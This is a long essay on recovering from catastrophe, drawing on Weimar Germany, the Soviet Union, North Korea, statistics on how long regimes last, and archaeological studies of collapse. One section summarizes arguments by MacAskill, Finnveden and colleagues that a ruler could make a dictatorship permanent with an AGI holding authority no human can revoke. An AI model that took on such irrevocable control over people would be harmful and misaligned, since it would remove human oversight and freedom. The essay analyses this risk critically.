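On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the parliament building. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and assembly, the privacy of letters and phone calls, and protection against detention without trial. Hermann Göring now controlled the Prussian police, which Papen had seized, and had already enrolled about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from the Nazis' paramilitary forces. They arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote on 5 March and needed their nationalist allies for a majority.

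On 23 March 1933, with storm troopers in the building, parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without it. The Communist members could not vote because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad. By mid-July the government had taken over the states, purged the civil service, broken up the trade unions and banned every other party. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had the leaders of his own storm troopers murdered, along with Schleicher. Hindenburg died that August, and Hitler took over the president's powers. Soldiers then swore personal loyalty to him.

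The depression also weakened resistance directly. In March 1920, a general strike helped defeat a military coup in Berlin within a week. When Papen seized Prussia in 1932, union leaders decided against another strike, partly because millions of unemployed people could have taken the strikers' jobs. This is good evidence that people lose political power when others can easily replace them at work.

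Unemployment fell below one million in 1937, but democracy didn't return. This is an example of hysteresis. The people who might have organized a return to democracy were in camps, in exile, dead or afraid. The economic recovery even helped the dictatorship, since many Germans credited Hitler with it.

### Rearmament, war and genocide

Rearmament made up a growing part of that recovery. Military spending rose from about 1% of national income in 1933 to almost a fifth in 1938. Arms factories needed imported metals and fuel, but Germany was short of the foreign currency to pay for them. Conquest was one way to ease the shortage. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, it took the Austrian central bank's gold and currency, which were worth more than Germany's own remaining reserves.

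Historians disagree about how much economic pressure contributed to the war. Tim Mason argued that shortages and discontented workers pushed Hitler into attacking Poland in 1939. Richard Overy replied that the economy was under control and that Hitler was not escaping from a domestic crisis. Hitler had already written in the 1920s about conquering land in the east, so the shortages more plausibly influenced the war's timing than caused it.

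The police state made it much harder for anyone to stop Hitler. Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned in August 1938 over the plan to attack Czechoslovakia, and several officers discussed arresting Hitler. They gave up when Britain and France let him take the border territory he had demanded. Other Germans had no parliament, free newspaper or independent union through which to object.

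War then led to murder on a far larger scale, and most of the Jews the Nazis killed lived in countries that Germany invaded or dominated after 1939. Within Germany, Doerr and colleagues found that cities exposed to Danatbank later persecuted Jews somewhat more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on an index of attacks on synagogues, deportations and letters to an antisemitic newspaper. The statistical evidence for this link is fairly weak.

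### Why democracy survived the depression elsewhere

The United States had a depression about as deep as Germany's. Around a quarter of its workers were unemployed in early 1933, and some 9,000 banks had failed since 1930. Voters replaced President Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt, who closed every bank for several days and then let the sound ones reopen. Congress soon created deposit insurance. American democracy was far from complete, because southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, but elections, courts and Congress still functioned.

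Britain is a weaker test because its slump was milder and none of its major banks failed. It left the gold standard in September 1931, which let it lower interest rates. The British Union of Fascists never won a seat in parliament.

In Sweden more than a fifth of trade union members were out of work, and the collapse of Ivar Kreuger's business empire in 1932 weakened the banks. The next year the Social Democrats agreed to support farm prices, and in return the Farmers' League voted for public works. The deal gave both workers and farmers a reason to support the government. No such coalition formed in Germany, where Protestant farmers voted for the Nazis in large numbers.

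A severe depression was therefore not enough to end democracy. It may not be necessary either, since Benito Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922. But the Nazis' election result in 1928 suggests that they would have remained a minor party without the depression.

The other causes are harder to identify because Germany differed from the other three countries in several ways at once. It had lost a world war, its democracy was only 14 years old, and many of its judges, officers and landowners had never accepted the republic. The republic's youth alone doesn't explain its failure, because Czechoslovakia's democracy was just as young and also went through a deep depression, but lasted until Germany began to dismember the country in 1938.

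The actions of conservative leaders may have mattered more. Hindenburg used his emergency powers to help Hitler. In Finland in early 1932, armed supporters of the far-right Lapua movement gathered in Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and demanded a new government. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative whom the movement had helped to elect, used emergency powers against them and told the men over the radio to go home, which they did.

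These comparisons can rule out simple explanations, but they can't establish which combination of conditions was necessary. Researchers study Germany so closely because the outcome was so bad, and one case can't show how often a country with a similar economy, extremist party and leaders would avoid dictatorship.

### Defeat and two different recoveries

Germans did not bring down the regime themselves, though a few came close to killing Hitler. In November 1939 a bomb planted by Georg Elser, a carpenter, exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. In July 1944 a group of officers wounded him with another bomb. The regime executed thousands of people afterwards, and the army fought on until Soviet troops had taken Berlin. About half of the German soldiers who died in the war died in its last ten months.

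The Nazi regime fell because it lost a war against countries it didn't control. Bostrom's judgement that humanity could recover from a decade-long "Nazi-style Reich" seems reasonable for a regime with powerful enemies, but a dictatorship that ruled the whole world would have no such enemies, and one with nuclear weapons might deter them. No one can know how long Hitler's government would have lasted if it had avoided war with the Soviet Union and the United States, and its twelve years in power are too few to show whether it could have survived his death.

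West Germany's economy recovered quickly. In 1946, industry in the western occupation zones produced about a third as much as in 1936. The Western Allies introduced a new currency in June 1948, and German officials lifted many price controls. Industrial output rose by about half in six months and passed its 1936 level in 1950. Average income passed its 1938 level in about 1954.

The economic historian Werner Abelshauser estimated that western Germany, despite its ruined cities, had more industrial plant in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the losses from bombing. Millions of refugees brought skills, the United States sent aid, and in 1953 foreign creditors wrote off about half of the country's debt. West Germany recovered from severe damage with a great deal of help, so its recovery provides little evidence about what would happen after a worldwide collapse.

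Political institutions also recovered quickly. A new constitution took effect in May 1949, and West Germans voted in free elections that August. Many of the constitution's drafters had been active in politics before 1933, and they tried to correct the Weimar Republic's faults. For example, parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, a rule that Satyanath and colleagues trace to Prussia. Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis dismissed him in 1933. If the dictatorship had lasted 60 years, hardly anyone with political experience from before it would have been alive.

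Attitudes and officials changed more slowly. In American surveys in the late 1940s, about half of German respondents thought Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. In 1957, about three-quarters of senior officials in the West German justice ministry were former Nazi Party members.

East and West Germans had the same past, and defeat removed Hitler's regime in both places, but what replaced it depended on which army occupied them. In the East, the Soviet authorities put Communists in charge, and Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in June 1953. The dictatorship lasted until 1989, when Moscow declined to save it and huge crowds marched in Leipzig and other cities. A 20-year-old from Leipzig who voted in November 1932 was 77 by the next free parliamentary election, in March 1990. By then East German workers produced less than half as much as West Germans, although the two regions had been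 about equally productive before the war.

### What nobody could restore

The Second World War killed at least 60 million people. That figure includes deaths in the war in Asia, which began with Japan's invasion of China in 1937 and which Germany did not cause. German forces and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews. They also killed some three million Soviet prisoners of war and hundreds of thousands of Roma and disabled people.

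The Holocaust also destroyed whole communities. About 3.3 million Jews lived in Poland before the war, and roughly nine in ten were dead by its end. In hundreds of Polish towns where Jews once spoke Yiddish and prayed in Hebrew, almost nobody now speaks either language. In Thessaloniki, Greece, Jews had spoken a form of Spanish since their ancestors fled Spain in the 1490s. In 1943 the Germans deported almost all of them, more than 40,000 people, and most died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. There are still fewer Jews in the world than in 1939.

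Germany had about half a million Jews in 1933. Around 90,000 people belong to its Jewish congregations today, but most of them, or their parents, came from the former Soviet Union after 1989. They have built new communities in cities where few descendants of the prewar communities remain.

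## The Soviet Union, North Korea and the prospect of a permanent dictatorship

Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule, so the Soviet Union and North Korea are better evidence of how long such a regime can last if no invasion overthrows it. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years and lost power in 1991 without a foreign invasion. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a famine and two changes of leader. For at least part of that time, both regimes were totalitarian, meaning they tried to control almost every area of life through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and command of the press, the army and the economy.

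### How the Soviet dictatorship ended

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan blames the Soviet collapse mainly on failed succession. Joseph Stalin ruled until he died in March 1953 and faced no serious threat from inside the country, although his policies had starved millions of people. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace him, kept the one-party state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and denounced Stalin in 1956. Caplan thinks this demoralized loyal Communists, because their own party now agreed with its enemies that Stalin had been a tyrant.

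Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and stopped public discussion of the party's past, but they did not bring back mass killing. They grew old in office, and three leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985. By then, reliable veterans of Stalin's time were hard to find, and the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54.

By then many senior officials had seen richer countries for themselves. Alexander Yakovlev, who shaped much of Gorbachev's policy of openness, had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Soviet income per person was roughly a third of the American level, growth had almost stopped, and the price of oil, a vital export, fell by about half in 1986. The regime had been secure under Stalin, when Soviet citizens were much poorer, but people at the top had since stopped believing that their system would overtake its rivals.

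Gorbachev's reforms soon went further than he intended. He let newspapers criticize the government, and in March 1989 voters could choose between rival candidates for many seats in a new parliament. Later that year he declined to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Elections in the Soviet republics in 1990 gave nationalists parliaments of their own. Half-finished economic reforms weakened central planning before markets could replace it, and shop shelves emptied. Hardliners tried to reverse the changes in August 1991, but troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December.

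Caplan concludes that the Soviet leaders could have gone on as before but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to do so. In a 2010 blog post for the economics website Econlib, he wrote that Gorbachev's generation "weren't evil enough to retain power," and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and survived.

Romania is a problem for this view. Nicolae Ceaușescu was not a reformer, and in December 1989 his forces shot protesters in Timișoara. The army changed sides within days, and soldiers executed him on Christmas Day. A ruler who is willing to kill still needs people who will carry out the killing. Caplan's explanation is also hard to test, because it is easy to judge how determined a ruler was by whether he survived.

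After the Soviet regime ended, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became stable democracies, but Russia held competitive elections for only about a decade before Vladimir Putin built a new dictatorship.

### How the Kim family has stayed in power

Kim Il-sung took power in the north of Korea under Soviet occupation, and China's army saved his government from defeat in late 1950. He purged the rivals who challenged him in 1956. His government sorted families into loyal, wavering and hostile classes, based partly on what their ancestors had done before and during the Korean War. It organized households into neighbourhood units that reported on their members, sold radios that could only receive state stations, and sent whole families to prison camps for one person's offence. These methods discouraged revolt and kept people of doubtful loyalty out of important jobs.

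North Korea's worst test came in the 1990s. Moscow stopped supplying cheap oil and other goods, fertilizer production fell, and floods in 1995 ruined crops. The state could no longer provide the rations that most city dwellers relied on. Perhaps 600,000 to 1 million people died, out of a population of about 22 million.

North Korea's famine did not cause a revolt. The government protected supplies to the army and to Pyongyang while the industrial northeast went hungry. Starving people spent their energy looking for food, and some escaped to China. Officials also tolerated private markets that broke the state's socialist rules. Foreign aid helped the government survive too. Donors, including enemies such as the United States and South Korea, sent large amounts of food to keep people from starving, and at times it fed perhaps a third of the population.

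North Korea also managed two hereditary successions. Kim Il-sung publicly presented his son Kim Jong-il as heir in 1980, so the son had 14 years to install his own supporters before his father died in July 1994. Kim Jong-il's son, Kim Jong-un, had only about three years between his father's stroke and death in December 2011. He secured his position by force, executing his powerful uncle Jang Song-thaek in 2013. In 2017 two women killed his half-brother Kim Jong-nam by smearing a nerve agent on his face at a Malaysian airport. American and South Korean officials blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

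Hereditary rule helps avoid the Soviet problem, because an heir whose claim rests on his family cannot easily denounce his father the way Khrushchev denounced Stalin. Kim Jong-un went to school in Switzerland and saw a much richer society, yet he did not liberalize. Other members of the elite may also fear change, because they could lose their positions and face trial if South Korea absorbed the North, as West Germany absorbed East Germany.

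Caplan uses North Korea as an example of a "hermit kingdom," which protects its ideology by cutting off the outside world. He expects such regimes to last for a few generations and then fall so far behind that their neighbours can overthrow them at little risk. North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea, whose central bank estimates the North's income per person at about a thirtieth of the South's. But attacking the North would still be very dangerous, because its artillery can reach Seoul, China has promised since 1961 to defend it, and it has tested nuclear weapons since 2006.

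Nuclear weapons can't explain the North Korean regime's survival through the famine or the first succession, because both came before its first nuclear test. They may matter more in future, since they make an invasion less likely, but they do nothing to stop a palace coup. Although the population is isolated, outside support has mattered to the state throughout. China accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade, and in 2024 North Korea signed a defence treaty with Russia and sent soldiers to fight against Ukraine.

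Albania shows that isolation can fail to preserve a dictatorship. Its dictator, Enver Hoxha, broke with China in 1978 and kept his country even more cut off than North Korea. He died in 1985, student protests spread in December 1990, and his party lost power in 1992. Unlike North Korea, Albania had no powerful patron, no nuclear weapons and no ruling dynasty, but the comparison doesn't show which of these would have kept the party in power.

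### How often do other dictatorships end?

The Soviet and North Korean regimes are extreme cases, each lasting much longer than most autocracies. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, presents data on 280 autocratic regimes. It counts a regime as ending when a different group takes power, not when the leader changes within the same ruling group, so North Korea has had one regime under three leaders.

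About half of all regime changes in their account replace one autocracy with another. In 1979, for example, Iranians overthrew the shah, and clerics soon took power. A country can therefore remain unfree for generations even if its individual dictatorships are fragile, so data on regime length usually understate how long oppression lasts. The same data are also a reason to doubt that any particular ruler's order is permanent, because rulers and their goals change even when dictatorship continues.

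Researchers at V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, study how often countries recover from autocratization, a substantial decline in their democratic institutions. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a reversal only when democratization closely follows the decline and is linked to it. Nord counts 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, of which 102, or 52%, ended in such a reversal. According to the paper's published abstract, the share rises to 73% for the last 30 years, and 90% of reversals restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy.

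These figures include declines that began in countries that were already autocratic. V-Dem found that in 46% of the episodes that began in democracies, democracy broke down and the country then reversed the breakdown. Most of these reversals were quick, coming on average within five years of the start of the decline. The Maldives and Zambia are recent examples.

This is encouraging for a democracy in its first years of decline, but much less relevant to a state like North Korea, where hardly anyone remembers another system. A rebound can also fade, and repeated authoritarian episodes may make later recoveries harder.

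### Caplan's dilemma and two estimates of the risk

Caplan argues that totalitarian rulers need successors who share their ideology if the regime is to last. But to keep up with freer countries, they have to borrow ideas and technology from them, which exposes those successors to evidence that other people live better. China faced this dilemma after Mao Zedong died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping opened the economy, and the Communist Party kept power but stopped trying to control nearly every part of life.

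A totalitarian world government would remove the dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable, though each extra country would increase the chance that one liberalized and made the others look bad.

For the same reason, Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make such regimes last much longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet state kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to it came from hidden sceptics inside the party, whom cameras would not have revealed. Caplan worries more about brain scans that could detect private doubts, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

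Caplan put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since 25% of anything larger would exceed 5%. He calls the numbers guesswork, and they don't come from a statistical model. They are mainly useful for showing how much his argument depends on rival states, since his estimate is 250 times higher with one country than with no fall in the number of countries.

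*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, breaks the problem into three conditions. A totalitarian regime has to arise, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. The first condition is easy to meet, since such regimes already exist, but no regime has come close to meeting the other two. War, internal resistance and failed succession have ended past totalitarian governments, and AI might remove each of these obstacles.

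Its rough calculation, for about the next century, uses slightly different steps. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%.

A reader who expects more from AI may find the first figure too low, but raising it to 100% would bring the total only to 1.25%. The last figure matters more, and 80,000 Hours sets it low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. The estimate therefore depends on people taking the danger seriously.

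The two estimates conflict less than they may seem to. Caplan allows ten times as many years for the regime to arise. 80,000 Hours also describes a case that Caplan's definition excludes, in which a dictatorship in one large country becomes permanent while the rest of the world stays free. That could leave hundreds of millions of people under permanent dictatorship without determining everyone else's future.

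### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed technical case that permanence is possible. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or longer.

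*Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill's essay for Forethought, summarizes how this could work. A dominant government writes a constitution, trains an AGI to understand and enforce it, and gives the AGI authority over the police and army, which by then consist largely of machines, and over any attempt to build rival machines. The government keeps copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy it. As the working systems learn and change, the government reloads the original version to check that they still follow the original goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant.

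Copying protects the goals from accidental damage better than any human tradition could. Suppose that each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and that the system always follows the majority. The chance that most copies are corrupted at the same check is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%, with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The guards can replace any damaged copies after each check. But voting gives no protection against an error that was in every copy from the beginning.

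A regime also needs the power to carry out the goals it preserves. The argument therefore holds only if machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and if the regime can hold off any rival with similar machines.

MacAskill describes other ways rulers could outlast the usual sources of change. Medicine might end ageing. Kim Il-sung is said to have funded longevity research and received transfusions of young people's blood, though he died at 82. A ruler might also make digital copies of his or her own mind. In MacAskill's example, every member of Stalin's Politburo could have been a copy of Stalin. A government that could design its future citizens might make them sincerely love the regime, and it would then have little need for police.

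MacAskill thinks a democratic constitution could persist by the same means as a dictatorship, and he considers some binding AI-enforced treaties desirable. A lasting order is therefore not always an existential catastrophe. He is especially worried about one-person rule because the people who win struggles for power may be unusually cruel, and because a dictator never has to listen to a moral argument.

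### Which ways out could AI close?

The AI capabilities needed to block each historical way out of dictatorship differ greatly. The judgments below are rough, and they assume a government that wants to use AI this way.

| How dictatorships have ended or softened | What AI would have to do | Capability required |
|---|---|---|
| Protest grows into a revolt | Find organizers early and control large crowds | Existing tools help against local protest; a national revolt would require machines that can police cities |
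| Soldiers refuse orders or stage a coup | Replace enough troops and watch the rest | Dependable autonomous weapons that a small, trusted staff can maintain |
| Officials lose faith | Detect private doubts, or do the officials' jobs | Much more reliable lie detection, or AI that can replace most of the state's staff |
| The ruler dies | Keep pursuing the ruler's goals | AGI whose goals its owner can set and verify |
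| The ruler or an heir chooses reform | Refuse that person's orders | The same AGI, with authority that no human can revoke |
| Richer rivals tempt, outcompete or invade | Stay ahead of every rival, or make conquest impossible | A large and lasting lead in AI, or technology that strongly favours defence |

AI is closest to weakening the first two ways out. That might have let the August 1991 coup succeed, but a government with perfect AI surveillance could still appoint a reformer, as the Soviet party did when it chose Gorbachev in 1985.

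Replacing officials who doubt the regime with AI would do more to make a dictatorship permanent, because the dictator would no longer need a large elite whose members compare their country with others. It would not remove the dictator's own doubts or settle who succeeds him. North Korea has managed both problems without AI so far, but each succession there depended on the character of one man.

Reform from above is the hardest route out of a dictatorship to block, because the ruler would have to want to block it. An AGI that obeys its ruler will also obey an order to hold free elections. One that refuses such orders has taken away some of the ruler's power, and few dictators would want to share authority with a machine they could not overrule. They might arrange for the AGI to take full control only when they die, but their family, generals and engineers would then have years to prevent the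 handover or change the AGI's instructions. A ruler who stopped ageing would avoid the problem of heirs, but could still change their mind about reform over the following centuries.

MacAskill answers that people may one day be able to alter their own minds so that their beliefs never change, and that a zealot might choose to do so. This would remove the last obstacle to a permanent dictatorship, but it requires a far more advanced science of the mind than a surveillance state does.

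### What the yearly risk implies

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate stays at h, the chance that the regime lasts T years is

(1 − h)^T.

A regime with a 1% risk of ending each year has a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. At 0.1% the chance is 37%, and at 0.01% it is 90%. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the regime more than 8,000 times as likely to last that long.

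We can't tell from past experience which of these figures applies to a very durable regime. A regime with an annual hazard rate of 1% has a 46% chance of lasting 78 years, as North Korea's has, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 92% chance. North Korea's survival so far therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one. Some regimes will also last a long time by luck. If 280 regimes each had a 4% chance of falling every year, we would still expect about 12 of them to last 78 years.

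Uncertainty about the hazard rate makes very long rule more likely than a single best guess of the rate suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a future regime's annual hazard rate is 1% and a 10% chance that AI has reduced it to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Using the average hazard rate of about 0.9% would instead give a chance of about 0.01%. The likelihood of very long rule therefore depends more on whether any regime can reach the very low rate than on how long a typical dictatorship lasts.

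The hazard rate could also fall over time, as it would for a ruler who reached MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity." Such a ruler would not need permanent security at the start. If the rate were 1% a year in the first century and halved in each century after that, the regime would have about a 13% chance of lasting forever, because the yearly risks would add up to a finite total. But nothing guarantees that the rate would keep falling, and if it stopped falling while still above zero, the regime would eventually end.

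Totalitarianism is much less likely to last if the world is divided among rival states. Suppose there are ten totalitarian states, each with an independent annual hazard rate of 0.1%. Each has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but the chance that all ten do is 0.37^10, or about 0.005%. If even one became free and prosperous, the people and officials of the other nine would again have a better society to compare their own with, and perhaps somewhere to flee.

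A state that falls may not become free. If half of the collapses produced another totalitarian regime, as a pessimistic reader of Geddes and colleagues might assume, the chance that no free state appeared in 1,000 years would rise, but only to about 0.7%.

Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. Ten governments might buy their police and military AI from one supplier, or join an alliance that crushed any member's revolution. If they were linked so closely that they all survived or fell together, the chance that all ten lasted would be 37%, the same as for one. The communist governments of Eastern Europe were linked in this way. Moscow's troops kept them in power for decades, and when Moscow stopped protecting them, most fell within a few months. For this reason, Caplan counts the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation.

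Competition might also end without a single winner. MacAskill describes a world in which defence becomes so much easier than attack that every state can hold its territory indefinitely. Free countries could survive, and their example might still attract people elsewhere, but they could not liberate anyone by force.

### Machine errors, rivals and unforeseen change

A ruler would need to make sure the AGI worked as intended before giving it full control. Totalitarian governments would struggle to do this because people are afraid to report problems. An engineer who found a fault in the leader's AGI might stay silent. Even clear warnings can be ignored, as when Stalin dismissed overwhelming evidence in 1941 that Germany was about to invade. But a faulty AGI would not necessarily free anyone. It might break down and leave the state unable to function, or it might stay in control and pursue goals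 that neither the ruler nor the public wanted, which could be just as permanent.

Insiders are a danger to a dictator even if the technology works. In June 1953, less than four months after Stalin died, his colleagues arrested the police chief Lavrentiy Beria because they feared he would turn on them, and they later shot him. They were rivals for power but shared an interest in a system that did not kill its own leaders, which helped end the worst of the terror. People close to a future dictator would have even stronger reasons to act early, since a permanent order could exclude them and their descendants forever. Their best chance would be while the ruler still needed them to build and install the machines.

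Whether foreign competitors would act in time is disputed. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subdue the others. Caplan replied that modern communications made it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. His reply is stronger if progress is gradual and ideas leak, but weaker if AI speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then grow very large before anyone caught up.

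An evolutionary psychologist raises a longer-term doubt in the online discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* Over thousands of generations, natural selection would change both rulers and subjects, favouring any trait that helped people escape control. The psychologist argues that the regime's AI would have to adapt too, because people would eventually find the weaknesses of an AI whose values stayed fixed. But if its values changed, the original order would not be permanent.

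The second half of this argument confuses goals with methods. A chess program can change its tactics in every game while always trying to win, and an AGI might similarly change its policing without changing its purpose. Others in the discussion pointed out that a government with advanced technology could also control reproduction, and that software can improve much faster than people evolve. The psychologist asked a better question, which was why a ruler with such capable machines would keep an oppressed population at all. The ruler might let it die out, which would be extinction instead of dictatorship.

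Biology is only one source of change over such periods. New inventions, religions and wars have repeatedly upset governments that seemed secure. MacAskill thinks this turmoil could end, much as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles. Once a civilization had discovered nearly every technology, few inventions would be left to surprise its rulers. If he is right, a would-be permanent regime would face the greatest danger in its first centuries, while people were still discovering new technologies.

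Nobody knows whether or when that period would end. The Catholic Church has existed continuously as an organization for well over a thousand years, longer than any modern state, but its teaching has changed in that time. It once approved the execution of heretics and now defends religious freedom. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could fairly answer that the Church had to pass its beliefs on to new people in every generation, and that an AGI would not have to.

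## How past societies recovered from collapse

The survivors of a collapse usually want to rebuild, whereas a dictatorship may last because its rulers prevent change. Archaeologists and historians know of hundreds of societies that shrank, broke up or lost their governments. In most places people rebuilt something comparable, although it often took several generations and sometimes many centuries.

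### Population downturns over 30,000 years

The broadest comparison, *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024), covers 154 population downturns in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over about 30,000 years. Hardly any of these populations left written records, so the archaeologists estimated their size from radiocarbon dates.

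Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a burnt seed or a bone as a range of possible years. Riris and colleagues added up the ranges for all the samples from a region to get a curve of human activity over time. More people leave more hearths, bones and rubbish, so a dip in the curve suggests that fewer people lived there. The researchers then fitted a model of steady growth to each region and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it. They counted a period as a downturn when the real curve fell below the simulated range.

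The study measured recovery by comparing three points on the curve: the level at the start of the downturn (b), the lowest level (x) and the level at the end (e).

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

A score of 1 means a full return to the starting level, and 0 means no recovery. If activity falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90, it has dropped by 40 and is still 10 short, so the score is (2 × 40)/(40 + 10) − 1 = 0.6. The median score was 0.64. A population with that score that ended below its starting level had made up almost four-fifths of its loss. The formula also gives a score below zero to a population that ends far above its starting level, as happened in eleven downturns in the Caribbean, Korea and central China.

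The median downturn lasted 98 years. Just under a third were over within 50 years, and about a fifth lasted more than 500. Activity fell by more than half in about a third of downturns. A downturn ends when the curve returns to the range the growth model predicts, even if it is still below its starting level, as it was in 86% of cases. Full recovery therefore usually took longer than the downturn itself, and in many cases another downturn began before the population had fully recovered.

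Riris and colleagues also found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted them better and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. The archaeologists suggest that survivors may have passed on useful knowledge or invested in better infrastructure, though they call this speculation.

Part of this pattern may come from how frequency was calculated. Each downturn's frequency was its place in the region's sequence divided by the downturn's length, so a region's fifth downturn scores ten times higher if it lasts 50 years than if it lasts 500. Short downturns are probably also shallower, so frequency and resilience could rise together even if nobody had learned anything from earlier crises.

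Riris and colleagues included only regions where earlier researchers had reported a significant downturn, so their sample can't show how often societies avoid one. The curves also don't show who was living in a region. If drought killed or drove out one group and another moved in a century later, the curve would show a recovery even though the first group's language and customs might have disappeared.

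### Why the end of a state is not a collapse

In 2023 Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, and colleagues studied how long premodern states lasted, using a method from medical research on how the risk of death changes with age. They analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and checked the results against 291 from a second database. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a BBC article by Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, reports that in both databases a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then stayed high but roughly level. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Scheffer told Resource, for *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that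 the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival.

The way states were selected may explain some of this curve. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes only states whose institutions could work without a charismatic ruler. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died might not qualify, and leaving out such cases would make young states look safer than they were. The average risk could also level off after 200 years even if each surviving state was becoming weaker, because many of the fragile states had gone by then.

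Scheffer and colleagues think that states lose resilience as they age. They cite Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before a collapse. This could be compatible with the finding that frequent downturns go with better recovery, though the two seem to conflict. A society might become more fragile over two centuries, and the people who live through its collapse might then build a more resilient one for their descendants.

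Many of the state endings in Kemp's dataset were changes of ruler or government rather than collapses. The dataset counts Rome's change from a republic to an empire, although the roads, cities and army remained, and Chinese coups in which one dynasty replaced another. It also includes severe collapses such as that of Mycenaean Greece, where palaces burned around 1200 BC, the population fell, and people stopped writing for roughly 400 years. Kemp wrote that the dataset would be far more useful if it separated real collapses from changes of ruler. Until someone does this, a rising risk that states will end is weak evidence of a rising risk of collapse.

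### Who gained and who lost

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp asks whether the collapse of a state was bad for most of the people who lived in it. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society organized through domination, in which a few people control everyone else's labour and resources. In his account, as summarized in *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), Goliaths formed when rulers had the conditions they needed, which were a resource they could seize and store, such as grain, better weapons than everyone else, and subjects who had nowhere else to go.

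Collapse brought relief to many of these subjects. Slaves could escape, farmers stopped paying heavy taxes, and debts disappeared along with the officials who enforced them. Kemp argues that states did most of their killing while they were expanding. European colonization, for example, killed up to 90% of the population in parts of the Americas and Australia, but historians seldom call it a collapse because Europe was growing. In Kemp's theory, inequality leads to corruption and feuds within the elite, which weaken a society until a drought or an invasion can bring it down.

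Some of the evidence that ordinary people benefited from collapse comes from skeletons, which in several places were taller and healthier afterward. But height is a poor guide to general well-being. In his blog series *Collections* (2022), Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, discusses research showing that people in the Roman Empire were shorter than those who lived before and after them, even though they ate better. The likely reason is that disease spread more easily through crowded towns and along trade routes.

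Collapse may also have reduced the number of people the land could feed. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, found that he could match estimates of the population of Europe, Asia and North Africa before AD 1000 by assuming that farmland supported about 12 people per square kilometre inside large states and only 4 outside them. If states caused this difference, many people would have died or never been born after a state fell and nothing replaced it. The survivors might still have been better off, but almost none of them left accounts of their lives, so it is hard to be confident either way.

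Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to bring the same relief. Roman farmers could keep growing food without an emperor, but few people today could feed themselves if trade stopped. Governments also have nuclear weapons, which they might use as order broke down. In recent decades, other countries have usually helped failing states recover, but in a worldwide collapse nobody would be left to help.

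### The western Roman Empire

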